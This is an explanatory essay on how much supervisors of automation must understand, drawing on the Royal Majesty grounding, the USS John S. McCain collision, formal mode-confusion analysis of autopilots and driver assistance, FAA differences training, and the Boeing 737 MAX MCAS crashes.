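The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty were wrong about its position for more than 30 hours. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the next evening on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

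A GPS receiver supplied the ship's position to an autopilot, which steered along the planned route and corrected for wind and current. If the receiver lost its satellite signals, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, speed log and gyrocompass. This estimate did not account for wind, current or waves pushing the ship sideways.

The NTSB found that the receiver made this change 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to its antenna separated. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions. Wind and sea from the east-northeast then carried the ship steadily off its track at only about half a mile an hour, for a total of seventeen miles.

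To signal its new state, the receiver sounded an alarm about as loud as a wristwatch's for a second or two and displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, in letters smaller than those of the position. It also displayed "SOL", which meant that no valid satellite position was available. Officers who looked at the main console instead saw no sign of the change, because the data link lacked the message that should have identified the receiver's mode.

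Other safeguards also failed. The crew had set the autopilot to sound an alarm if two positions differed by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot was not comparing the GPS with the ship's other radio navigation receiver, a Loran-C set, so it had no independent position to check against. Professional Mariner reports that the officers had left the depth alarm at zero when they sailed from Bermuda instead of resetting it to three metres, and that at three metres it would have sounded over two earlier shoals.

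The NTSB's probable cause listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge first, followed by problems with training and design. The NTSB also criticised the international standards for both. The officers must have understood dead reckoning, which is a basic part of navigation, but they did not know that the receiver was using it. If they had regularly compared the receiver's position with a second source, they would have found out even if they had missed the alarm and the small letters.

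### Steering that had moved to another console

The destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017 when its helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The steering was working the whole time, but the destroyer turned left across the tanker's path, and the two ships collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died, according to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*.

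Several stations could steer the ship, but only one at a time. The helm and lee helm were consoles on the bridge, and aft steering was near the stern. The crew was running the system in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, according to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. In that mode, one station could take the steering without any action at the other.

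According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*, one sailor was controlling both steering and thrust as the ship entered the strait. The crew then changed this arrangement in heavy traffic. In findings that PassageMaker reprinted, the NTSB concluded that control of the steering probably passed to the lee helm during the change. The helmsman's controls no longer had any effect, so he concluded that the steering had failed. The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, but nobody was applying it.

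The crew had mismatched the throttles, so the two propeller shafts ran at different speeds and turned the ship further to the left. Then a sailor in aft steering took control without knowing that his station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, according to the Naval Safety Command, and the rudder swung hard to the left. Control moved between stations several more times.

A crew can take back steering control if they know it is at another console, but if they think the steering has failed, they look for a fault or a backup instead. The bridge had an emergency override button that returned steering to manual control. The NTSB found that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would have restored control and probably avoided the collision.

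The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Riviera's headline names touchscreens as the cause, and the NTSB did find that the design of the touchscreen controls made the operators' errors more likely. The Navy decided to replace them with mechanical controls. The crew also did not follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which includes warning nearby ships.

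### Counting the accidents

Four accidents chosen because they expose gaps in understanding cannot show how common such gaps are. In a 2023 study of 77 accident reports, ICAO found signs of dependence on automation in 28. These included 20 of the 41 reports for 2010 to 2021 (49%), leaving 8 of the 36 for other years (22%). An earlier analysis cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed.

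Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* covered ICAO's work under a headline about pilots' growing dependence on automation. The counts alone do not establish that dependence is growing, because they are shares of accidents and not accident rates, which would require the number of flights. Suppose that 20 of 100 accidents in one decade involve dependence on automation, and that better engines and weather forecasts then prevent three-quarters of the other 80. The next decade has 40 accidents, and the share involving dependence has risen from 20% to 50% even though the number is still 20. Counts of crashes involving driver assistance have the same problem.

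Part of the rise may also reflect changes in what investigators recorded. A researcher who searches old reports for signs of dependence on automation can find only what investigators wrote down. After the Nagoya crash and the FAA team's 1996 report, investigators had more reason to ask what a crew had understood about the automation's modes, and they had terms for describing it. Airlines have also replaced older aircraft with more automated ones, which gives crews more automation to depend on even if their attitude to it stays the same.

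Neither count measures missing knowledge directly. A pilot can select the wrong mode by a slip of the finger, or rely too heavily on a system he understands well. Over-reliance and poor understanding often occur together. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the Asiana crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *NTSB* (2014). The Nagoya crew is harder to classify, since they spent much of their last two minutes trying to counteract the automation.

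Hindsight also distorts judgements about which gaps led to accidents. Woods and Sarter describe how reviewers who know the outcome ask how a crew could possibly have missed the critical information. Anyone reading the Nagoya timetable can see the stabiliser moving towards its limit. The crew had 19 seconds from when the autopilots engaged to when the stabiliser stopped moving, and they were trying to land. Woods and Sarter add that accidents like these have many contributors, so a reviewer can pick any one and show that a small change to it would have prevented the crash. Missing knowledge is easy to pick because the investigator by then knows what the crew was missing.

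A fairer test would compare crews who had a particular gap with crews who did not. If a gap is common, investigators will find it in most crews that crash, whether or not it contributed. In Sarter and Woods's 1993 experiment, for example, most of the pilots forgot the autothrottle at first. Accident reports also leave out the flights on which a breakdown between crew and automation did not lead to an accident. Woods and Sarter found that such breakdowns occur in ordinary service, and that most have no serious consequences because the crew's expertise or the circumstances stop them from developing.

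## How much must a supervisor know about the machine?

The officers of the Royal Majesty did not know that their receiver had changed state, and the crew at Nagoya apparently did not know how to leave go-around mode. Investigators found these gaps after the accidents. Computer scientists can look for such gaps in advance by comparing a description of everything the machine can do with a description of what its supervisor believes about it. They can also use the comparison to work out the least a supervisor has to know, though for some machines no amount of knowledge would be enough.

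### Two diagrams that share events

Degani, whose cruise control had surprised him, developed one such method with the computer scientist Michael Heymann. They draw the machine as a state diagram, in which circles stand for states and arrows for the events that lead from one state to another. They draw the person's mental model of the machine as a second diagram, usually a simpler one. When a driver presses a button, the current state in both diagrams moves along the arrow labeled with that button. If the machine changes state and the driver has no sign of it, the current state moves only in the machine's diagram.

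The analyst starts both diagrams in their initial states, tries every event that could happen next, and records each pair of states that results, then repeats this from each new pair until no more appear. The list then contains every combination of machine state and belief that can arise. A pair need not match in every detail, because a supervisor does not have to tell all the machine's states apart, so Degani and Heymann group the machine's states into the modes that matter for the person's task and check the pairs against those modes.

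A person's model of a machine can fail to match the machine in three ways. In an error state, the person believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine would respond to an action that is available to the person, but the person's model leaves that response out. In an augmenting state, the person expects a response that the machine will not make. If the Japanese commission's inference was right, the Nagoya crew were in a state that was both augmenting and blocking, because they expected the landing mode button alone to work and did not know which selections would.

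### A car that silently stops steering

Suppose a car has a feature that can hold a set speed and steer along the lane. It has four states:

| State | What the feature controls | Events that lead out of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Main switch (to Standby) |
| Standby | Nothing | Set button (to Speed with steering); main switch (to Off) |
| Speed with steering | Speed and steering | Cancel button (to Standby); main switch (to Off); lane markings lost (to Speed only) |
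| Speed only | Speed | Cancel button (to Standby); main switch (to Off) |

When the camera can no longer detect the lane markings, the feature stops steering but keeps holding the speed. Nothing on the dashboard changes, and there is no sound. The steering stays off until the driver presses the cancel and then the set button again.

The driver's mental model has only three states: Off, Standby and On. The buttons work as they do in the real feature, and On means that the car is controlling both its speed and its steering. The model has no arrow for lost markings, because nobody told the driver about them. The two diagrams part company in three steps:

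| Step | Event | Actual state | State in the driver's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Off | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Driver presses the main switch | Standby | Standby | Yes |
| 2 | Driver presses the set button | Speed with steering | On | Yes |
| 3 | Camera loses the lane markings | Speed only | On | No |

The four states and three beliefs could form 12 pairs, but only the four in the table can arise. From either of the last two, using the cancel button or the main switch leads back to a pair already in the table.

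The final pair is an error state, but it is neither blocking nor augmenting, because both buttons still do what the driver expects. A driver could use the feature for months without discovering the mistake by pressing either button. If the designers changed the feature so that pressing the set button again restored the steering, the pair would also be a blocking state, because the driver would not know the button could do this.

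### What training cannot repair

Teaching the driver the missing state, so that the driver's diagram matches the machine's exactly, is not enough if the driver can observe neither the loss of the markings nor the new state. This can happen when low sun or a wet road stops a camera from detecting markings that a person sees clearly. Everything the driver has seen, heard and pressed is then the same whether the feature is in Speed with steering or in Speed only. Any rule for working out the state from that history gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The driver can at best keep both possibilities in mind.

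Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, build this limit into their definition of knowledge. A person can tell two situations apart only if the information available to that person differs between them. Their example is a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light can fail, the driver does not know that the fluid is above the critical level either.

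They ask that a supervisor's knowledge be sound, meaning that what the supervisor believes and infers is true, and adequate, meaning that the supervisor can always tell when the machine's behaviour is unacceptable. The driver with the three-state model does not have sound knowledge. Teaching the driver the fourth state makes that knowledge sound, but still not adequate if the driver is supposed to catch a loss of steering.

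| What the driver has learned | What the car signals | What the driver can conclude when the steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| Three states | Nothing | The car is steering (false) |
| Four states | Nothing | The car may or may not be steering |
| Three states | A chime and an unlabelled lamp | Something has happened, but not what |
| Four states | A chime and an unlabelled lamp | The car has stopped steering |

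Knowing about the fourth state helps the driver somewhat even without a signal. The driver can act as though the steering may have stopped, keeping both hands on the wheel and following the lane as if unaided. This is demanding, even though driver assistance already requires constant supervision, because the driver must guard at every moment against a change that a lamp could show.

The car's movement would eventually reveal the change, though perhaps late. At 70 miles an hour, a car angled one degree away from its lane moves sideways by about half a metre a second, and a typical motorway lane leaves it less than a metre to spare on each side.

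A driver with a perfect memory could have kept track of the state of Degani's cruise control, although Andre and Degani held that a display should make remembering unnecessary. Even a perfect memory would not let a driver keep track of the state of the silent steering feature.

Annunciation can sometimes replace part of a supervisor's training. A driver who had learned only three states would understand the message "steering off", whereas a pilot who had never learned what the VNAV ALT mode does would learn nothing useful from those letters. However well trained supervisors are, they still need annunciation, because training cannot make an unobservable change observable.

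### An autopilot that dropped its altitude limit

Airliners display their modes, but a design can still mislead pilots. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Everett Palmer described several cases in which a crew missed an assigned altitude.

In one of these, the crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and been cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed a limit on the climb, and selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, he turned a wheel to select a rate of about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

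The limit had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it when it started altitude capture, which was now supposed to stop the climb instead. Turning the wheel then cancelled the capture, and nothing was left to stop the aircraft. The only sign was a window on the mode display that had gone blank. Nobody could have read it in a tenth of a second, although the captain then had perhaps 15 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. His remark suggests that he did not know a limit could disappear after it had armed.

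Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, used this case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) to show how a computer can compare the two diagrams. In model checking, a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a condition holds in all of them. Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its vertical mode and whether the limit was armed, and the pilot's model with one, whether a limit was in force.

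That model rested on two beliefs that a pilot might reasonably hold. One is that the vertical mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the limit determines where it stops. The other is that an armed limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot's model and the autopilot agree if this condition holds after every event:

*The pilot believes a limit is in force* exactly when *(the limit is armed) or (the mode is altitude capture)*.

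The program took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer to find a sequence that breaks the condition. In that sequence, which is essentially what the captain did, the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already found the problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft levels off. When Rushby made this change and ran the program again, it found a new surprise, and repairing that one exposed another:

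| Version of the autopilot | Surprise that the program found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting a climb mode during altitude capture leaves the aircraft with no limit |
| Limit stays armed until the aircraft levels off | Selecting altitude hold on the way up disarms the limit |
| As above, but altitude hold leaves the limit armed | Pressing the limit's button again during capture disarms the limit, but the aircraft carries on with the capture |
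| As above, but the button does nothing during capture | None |

Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilots, so his analysis demonstrates a method but establishes nothing about the MD-88.

The knowledge a supervisor needs depends on the design. A pilot flying the original version has to learn the exception that touching the climb controls during altitude capture removes the limit. For the last version, the two simple beliefs are enough.

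Rushby also made his imaginary pilot forgetful by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief about the limit at any moment, and the mismatches returned. He then added a light that was on whenever the limit was armed and off otherwise, and had the pilot look at it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was then correct after each action.

The light works because the pilot checks it before acting. Drivers have no such prompt to check a lamp when the camera loses the markings, and the danger is that they will carry on as before. They need a signal that draws their attention, such as a chime, and a lamp that stays lit for anyone who missed the chime or forgot it.

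Simulator trials use real pilots but cover only a small fraction of what could happen. Model checking covers every sequence of events allowed by the description of the system, but represents the pilot only crudely, and Rushby recommends it as a supplement to trials. He suggests treating an operating manual as a mental model and checking its accuracy. An analyst could also test a pilot's model of one aircraft type against another type to find what a conversion course should emphasise.

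Rushby's diagrams leave out timing, so they do not show the captain's tenth of a second. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the technique with simulations that include timing, so that designers could find such problems early.

### The smallest model that gives full control

Rushby's method tests a mental model that somebody has already proposed. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, start from the machine and compute the smallest mental model that would let a person control it.

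They distinguish commands, which the person gives, from observations, which are events that the machine produces and the person can notice. A mental model gives "full control" if two conditions hold for every machine state *m* and every state *u* of the person's model that can occur together:

*commands(m) = commands(u)*

*observations(m) ⊆ observations(u)*

The upper line means that the person knows exactly which commands the machine will accept. If this condition fails, the pair is a blocking or an augmenting state. The lower line means that the machine never visibly does something the person thought impossible. The person may still expect observations that never occur, which Combéfis and Pecheur treat as harmless because the person has no control over those events.

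Their procedure for finding the smallest such model merges machine states that the person need not tell apart. It begins by grouping all the states that accept the same commands. If the same event leads from two states in one group to states in different groups, the procedure splits that group. It repeats this until no group needs splitting, and each remaining group becomes one state of the mental model.

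Combéfis and Pecheur illustrate this with the semi-automatic gearbox of a large vehicle, an example taken from Heymann and Degani. Its eight internal states are three gears at the low level, two at medium and three at high. The driver changes level with a lever. Within a level the gearbox shifts by itself, and the driver can hear it shift. Pushing the lever up from the low level usually selects medium, but from the third low gear it selects high. A driver who thinks only of low, medium and high therefore cannot predict what the lever will do.

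The smallest model that gives full control has five states: medium, high, and each of the three low gears. The lever does the same thing in the first and second low gears, but the driver must still tell them apart, because an upshift from the second changes what the lever will do and an upshift from the first does not.

A user's mental model can be much smaller than the full description of the machine. Combéfis and Pecheur described a household air conditioner, based on its user manual, as a system with 154 states and 885 transitions. The smallest mental model that allowed full control had 27 states and 150 transitions. It left out the fan speed, the swing of the air vents and whether the machine was actively cooling. It kept the temperature setting because the user must know that the "up" button is unavailable at the highest temperature. If the description instead treats the button as available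 but without effect, the model can omit the temperature too. How much a user must know therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes the machine.

For the silent steering feature, the procedure gives three states: Off, Standby and On. It merges "Speed with steering" and "Speed only" into On because the cancel button and the main switch do the same thing in both. The driver's faulty model therefore gives full control, in the narrow sense that every button does what the driver expects.

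Combéfis and Pecheur test for this problem separately, by checking whether the mode in the person's model is always the mode the machine is in. The analyst has to decide which differences count as modes. If steering counts, the procedure can no longer merge the two states, but the same visible history still leads to both, so no mental model can pass. If a chime sounds when the steering stops, the loss of the markings becomes an observation. A model can then pass, and the smallest that does has four states.

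Even the smallest model may be too much to learn at once. Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur (2015), in *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis*, point out that new operators would be useless until they had mastered the whole system. They propose dividing the model into smaller tasks that people can learn one at a time, with each task enough to control part of the machine. This is safe only if the machine cannot leave the part the person has learned on its own. A new driver could leave lane steering for a later lesson if the car had a separate button for speed control, but not if the set button always started both.

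### Limits of the method

Each part added to a machine can multiply the number of states that a full description must cover. Ten independent switches with two positions each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) tried their method on an autopilot model that NASA researchers had built in a prototyping tool, but it could not handle the full model.

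The usual remedy is to leave out detail. Rushby's description, for instance, included whether the aircraft was near its assigned altitude but not its height in feet. He argued that this would let the technique handle much larger systems, since hardware engineers routinely check descriptions with tens of millions of states. But the result applies only to the simplified version. In a review of the field, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu therefore describe formal verification as proving properties of an "appropriately scaled model".

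More computing power would help the analyst but not the supervisor. If the smallest adequate model of an autopilot had thousands of states, no pilot would learn it. Rushby suggests judging a design by the size of that model, since a machine whose smallest adequate model is large may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

People also do not carry state diagrams in their heads. Combéfis and his co-authors warn that their "mental model" is not a model of human cognition. According to *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017), the model that gives full control represents a perfect operator's understanding and does not show how a real operator could acquire it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) explains why people are much harder to model than machines. Engineers can model a machine because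 they are designing it, but a model of a person has to cover psychological, neurological and social influences that are hard to formalize.

This weakens a favourable result more than an unfavourable one. A real driver might misjudge whether the car is steering even when a perfect reasoner could tell from the available signals. But if a perfect reasoner could not tell, a real driver could not either, unless the analyst overlooked some cue. Rushby proposed narrowing the gap between the two by also testing the simplified models that Javaux's theory predicts.

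Another difficulty is that the analyst needs a specification to draw the machine's diagram. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, that engineers may often have to treat machine-learning components as black boxes. Arguably, engineers use such components mainly because nobody can write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. The components' behaviour may also shift when the outside world changes.

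An analyst can often still diagram the ordinary software around a learned component. In the car, a learned vision system might determine when the markings count as lost. The analyst cannot predict when that will happen, but can treat it as an event that may occur at any time and still conclude that the driver needs a signal. However, an instructor could not learn from the diagram which road conditions to warn drivers about. For a system without specified states, such as many AI agents, the analyst may not be able to draw a useful diagram at all.

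Lastly, a supervisor may know the right rule but not think of it in time. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert. Three of their pilots remembered the autothrottle only when asked. A diagram of what those pilots knew would still have included it, so a model checker would have found nothing wrong. Rushby's method does not cover failures of recall or overloaded attention, and Combéfis and his co-authors assume that the person never misses an observation through distraction. Moses and Shamo propose limiting how many inferences the imaginary supervisor can make at a given moment, which is more realistic, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

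## What does aviation require of pilots who supervise automation?

A state diagram can show what a pilot needs to know about an autopilot, but not whether a particular pilot knows it. Aviation regulators check this by making pilots pass a series of tests, and keep passing tests for as long as they fly.

### From a licence to an airliner

The American system is typical. A pilot learns to fly small aircraft by hand, earns a general licence, and then gains more ratings and experience. Flying for an airline, even as first officer, requires an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying as well as written and practical tests. To fly a Boeing 737, the pilot also needs a type rating for that aircraft.

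A type rating course starts with the aircraft's systems and procedures, taught in classrooms and on computers. The pilot then moves to a full flight simulator, where an instructor can fail an engine or a sensor at a bad moment and see how the pilot responds. An examiner gives the practical test at the end, usually in the simulator. The pilot then starts carrying passengers, at first supervised by a specially qualified captain.

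After that, captains must pass a proficiency check every year, and about halfway between checks they must either take another or complete a simulator session. First officers take checks less often. Both must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Many airlines instead design their own programme around training objectives and safety data, with the FAA's approval.

The recency rule covers take-offs and landings but not particular autopilot modes, so a pilot can satisfy it for years without using some of the descent modes. Trainers raised this point in interviews for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a working group of specialists from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and a pilots' union. The trainers suggested that recurrent training should cover whatever a pilot has not done recently.

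According to ICAO, a new automated system gives pilots four more things to learn: how the system works, how to operate it, how to monitor it, and how to recover from an unintended state. For the autothrottle in the San Francisco accident, pilots needed to know what HOLD does, which actions bring back speed control, that they must watch the airspeed until then, and how to restore thrust by hand.

### How the FAA grades a new version

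Manufacturers often sell a new version of an aircraft to airlines whose pilots already fly the old one. Repeating the whole type rating course would mostly waste the pilots' time, but skipping it could leave them unaware of what has changed. The FAA therefore grades the differences between the two versions from A to E, as its *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120–53A* (2007) describes.

The manufacturer usually starts by proposing a level. A panel of FAA specialists, called a Flight Standardization Board, then compares the new version with the old one, using as many of six standard tests as it needs. Its report sets minimum levels for training, checking and staying in practice. Airlines base their own courses on the report, and FAA inspectors use it when they approve those courses.

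| Level | Training that the difference calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | A minor change that a pilot can grasp from a description |
| B | Taught instruction, such as a computer-based course | Hydraulic systems of the Boeing 757-200 and 767-200 |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | A new system that takes practice to operate |
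| D | Practice on a device that reproduces full flying tasks | Displays and switch positions of the 767-200 and 767-400 |
| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | A version that handles differently, which usually needs a new type rating |

Pilots can normally fly both versions of an aircraft on one type rating if no difference exceeds Level D. However, some features, such as a head-up display, may call for Level E training without a new type rating.

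A low training level saves airlines a lot of money because pilots can take a Level B course without a simulator. The FAA also argued that common cockpit designs make operations safer, and noted that pilots had flown the 757 and 767 safely on a common rating for years. The weak point is that the board can grade only the differences it knows about, and it relies heavily on the manufacturer to describe them.

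### What designers must provide

Training cannot make up for equipment that behaves unpredictably, so a US regulation, 14 CFR 25.1302, also places duties on designers. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, quote its requirements that equipment behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Controls and displays must be clear, and the crew must be able to tell what effect their actions will have. As far as practicable, the design must also let skilled crews manage foreseeable mistakes. A car system that stops steering without any sign would not meet these requirements in an airliner.

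A different rule requires designers to work out what each equipment failure would do, judge how serious that would be, and add protection in proportion. Their judgement relies partly on a prediction of how the crew will respond, since a failure that a pilot corrects within seconds is less serious than one that continues. Instructors, in turn, can teach only what the manufacturer has told them about the aircraft. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers' prediction was wrong and the manufacturer did not tell instructors enough.

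### A function missing from the manuals

The FAA approved the first version of the MAX on 8 March 2017. It was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, as it does near a stall, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). Airliners do not normally fly at such angles, but Boeing still had to correct the feel, and it wanted the MAX to handle like the NG.

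Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. A pilot who was flying by hand, and had good reason to feel in direct control, was therefore also supervising an automatic function.

MCAS took its angle of attack from a single sensor. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement in the ordinary way, with the trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing a switch also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

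The manuals for Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not explain MCAS. The FAA had set training on the differences between the 737 NG and the MAX at Level B. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 737 Max cleared by FAA to take to the skies again* confirms that pilots did not need simulator training when the MAX entered service.

There was a technical argument for leaving MCAS out. Boeing expected it to operate only in conditions that airline pilots would rarely meet. If it operated by mistake, pilots would see what looked like a runaway stabiliser, for which they had memorised a procedure. On this view, they did not need to know about MCAS as long as they recognised its effect.

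But the FAA specialists who were deciding on the training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS, first designed for high speeds, to low speeds. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had learned of the extension in November 2016 and concealed it from those specialists. The admission was part of an agreement with the US Department of Justice over a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Because of the concealment, the FAA's training report left MCAS out, and so did the manuals and training materials of American airlines. A jury later acquitted the only technical pilot prosecutors charged.

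Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training at Level B, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

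### The reactions Boeing expected

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not, and classed this failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists the assumptions behind that judgement. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unintended movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised.

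Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. It also tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop.

However, the simulation left out the sensor fault that would cause the stabiliser to move. On a real aircraft, a sensor that wrongly reported a high angle of attack would trigger MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Alerts would also appear that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Boeing's test showed how pilots reacted to a moving stabiliser, but not whether they would pick out that movement from everything else that was happening. The difference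 Sarter and Woods found between knowing a fact and using it applies here, because every 737 pilot had learned the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

### Three flights

A Lion Air crew encountered the fault on the flight before the first crash. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser began moving nose-down, and the crew countered it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. After landing, the captain reported several of the alerts to an engineer.

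The same aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 with a different crew. The false reading had also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude displays, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for both values. After two nose-down movements, the crew extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, the movements resumed and occurred more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each one with the trim switches, but the last few only partly. They did not use the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died.

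On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of repeated nose-down movements to the runaway stabiliser procedure, along with an instruction for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left angle-of-attack sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, according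 to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), killing all 157 people on board.

A page about MCAS in the manual might have prevented the first accident, but not necessarily the second. The earlier Lion Air crew coped without such a page because the captain tried the switches and saw what happened. Four months after the FAA published the expanded procedure, the Ethiopian crew found the right switches but still lost the aircraft. A written procedure does not give pilots practice in carrying it out while the column shakes and the instruments disagree, and this one left them with a badly trimmed aircraft if they reached the switches late.

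The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and did not set out to judge the pilots. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return on 18 November 2020. Most of the changes to MCAS removed the need for a quick response from the pilot:

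| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | MCAS compares two sensors and does not act on readings more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| MCAS could act again each time the pilot released the trim switch | MCAS acts once, and not again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Repeated movements could leave the pilot unable to hold the nose up with the column alone | MCAS stops while the column can still control the nose |
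| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |

Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down false stabiliser commands. During the review, Boeing and the FAA had found another, extremely unlikely failure that would have needed timely action by the pilot. The FAA now required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

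Boeing also added or revised eight checklists for the 737 MAX, and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the proposed training with airline crews. Every US airline pilot had to complete special training, on the ground and in a simulator, before flying the MAX again. The FAA had to approve each American operator's revised training programme, as AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported.

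Boeing then ran the kind of test it had left out the first time. Four airline crews flew realistic scenarios in an engineering simulator, without being told to take any particular action. The scenarios drew on seven failures, including a sensor that read 40 degrees too high and one that broke off during take-off, and each crew faced at least four. This was a much better check on the assumptions, but four crews is a small sample. If one crew in ten would mishandle a certain failure, four crews would still all handle it correctly about two times in three.

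The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking what designers assume about pilots. In a paper presented in 2025, Neogi and colleagues reported that manufacturers had internal processes but that the industry still had no established document on how to validate such assumptions. A subcommittee of SAE International had begun drafting reports on the subject.

### Pilots who learned to fly the path by hand first

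The pilots at Nagoya met their airline's requirements, and no test on MCAS existed for pilots to take. Cases like these show that qualified pilots can have serious gaps in their understanding, but not how much worse pilots would do with less training or whether a different kind would serve them better.

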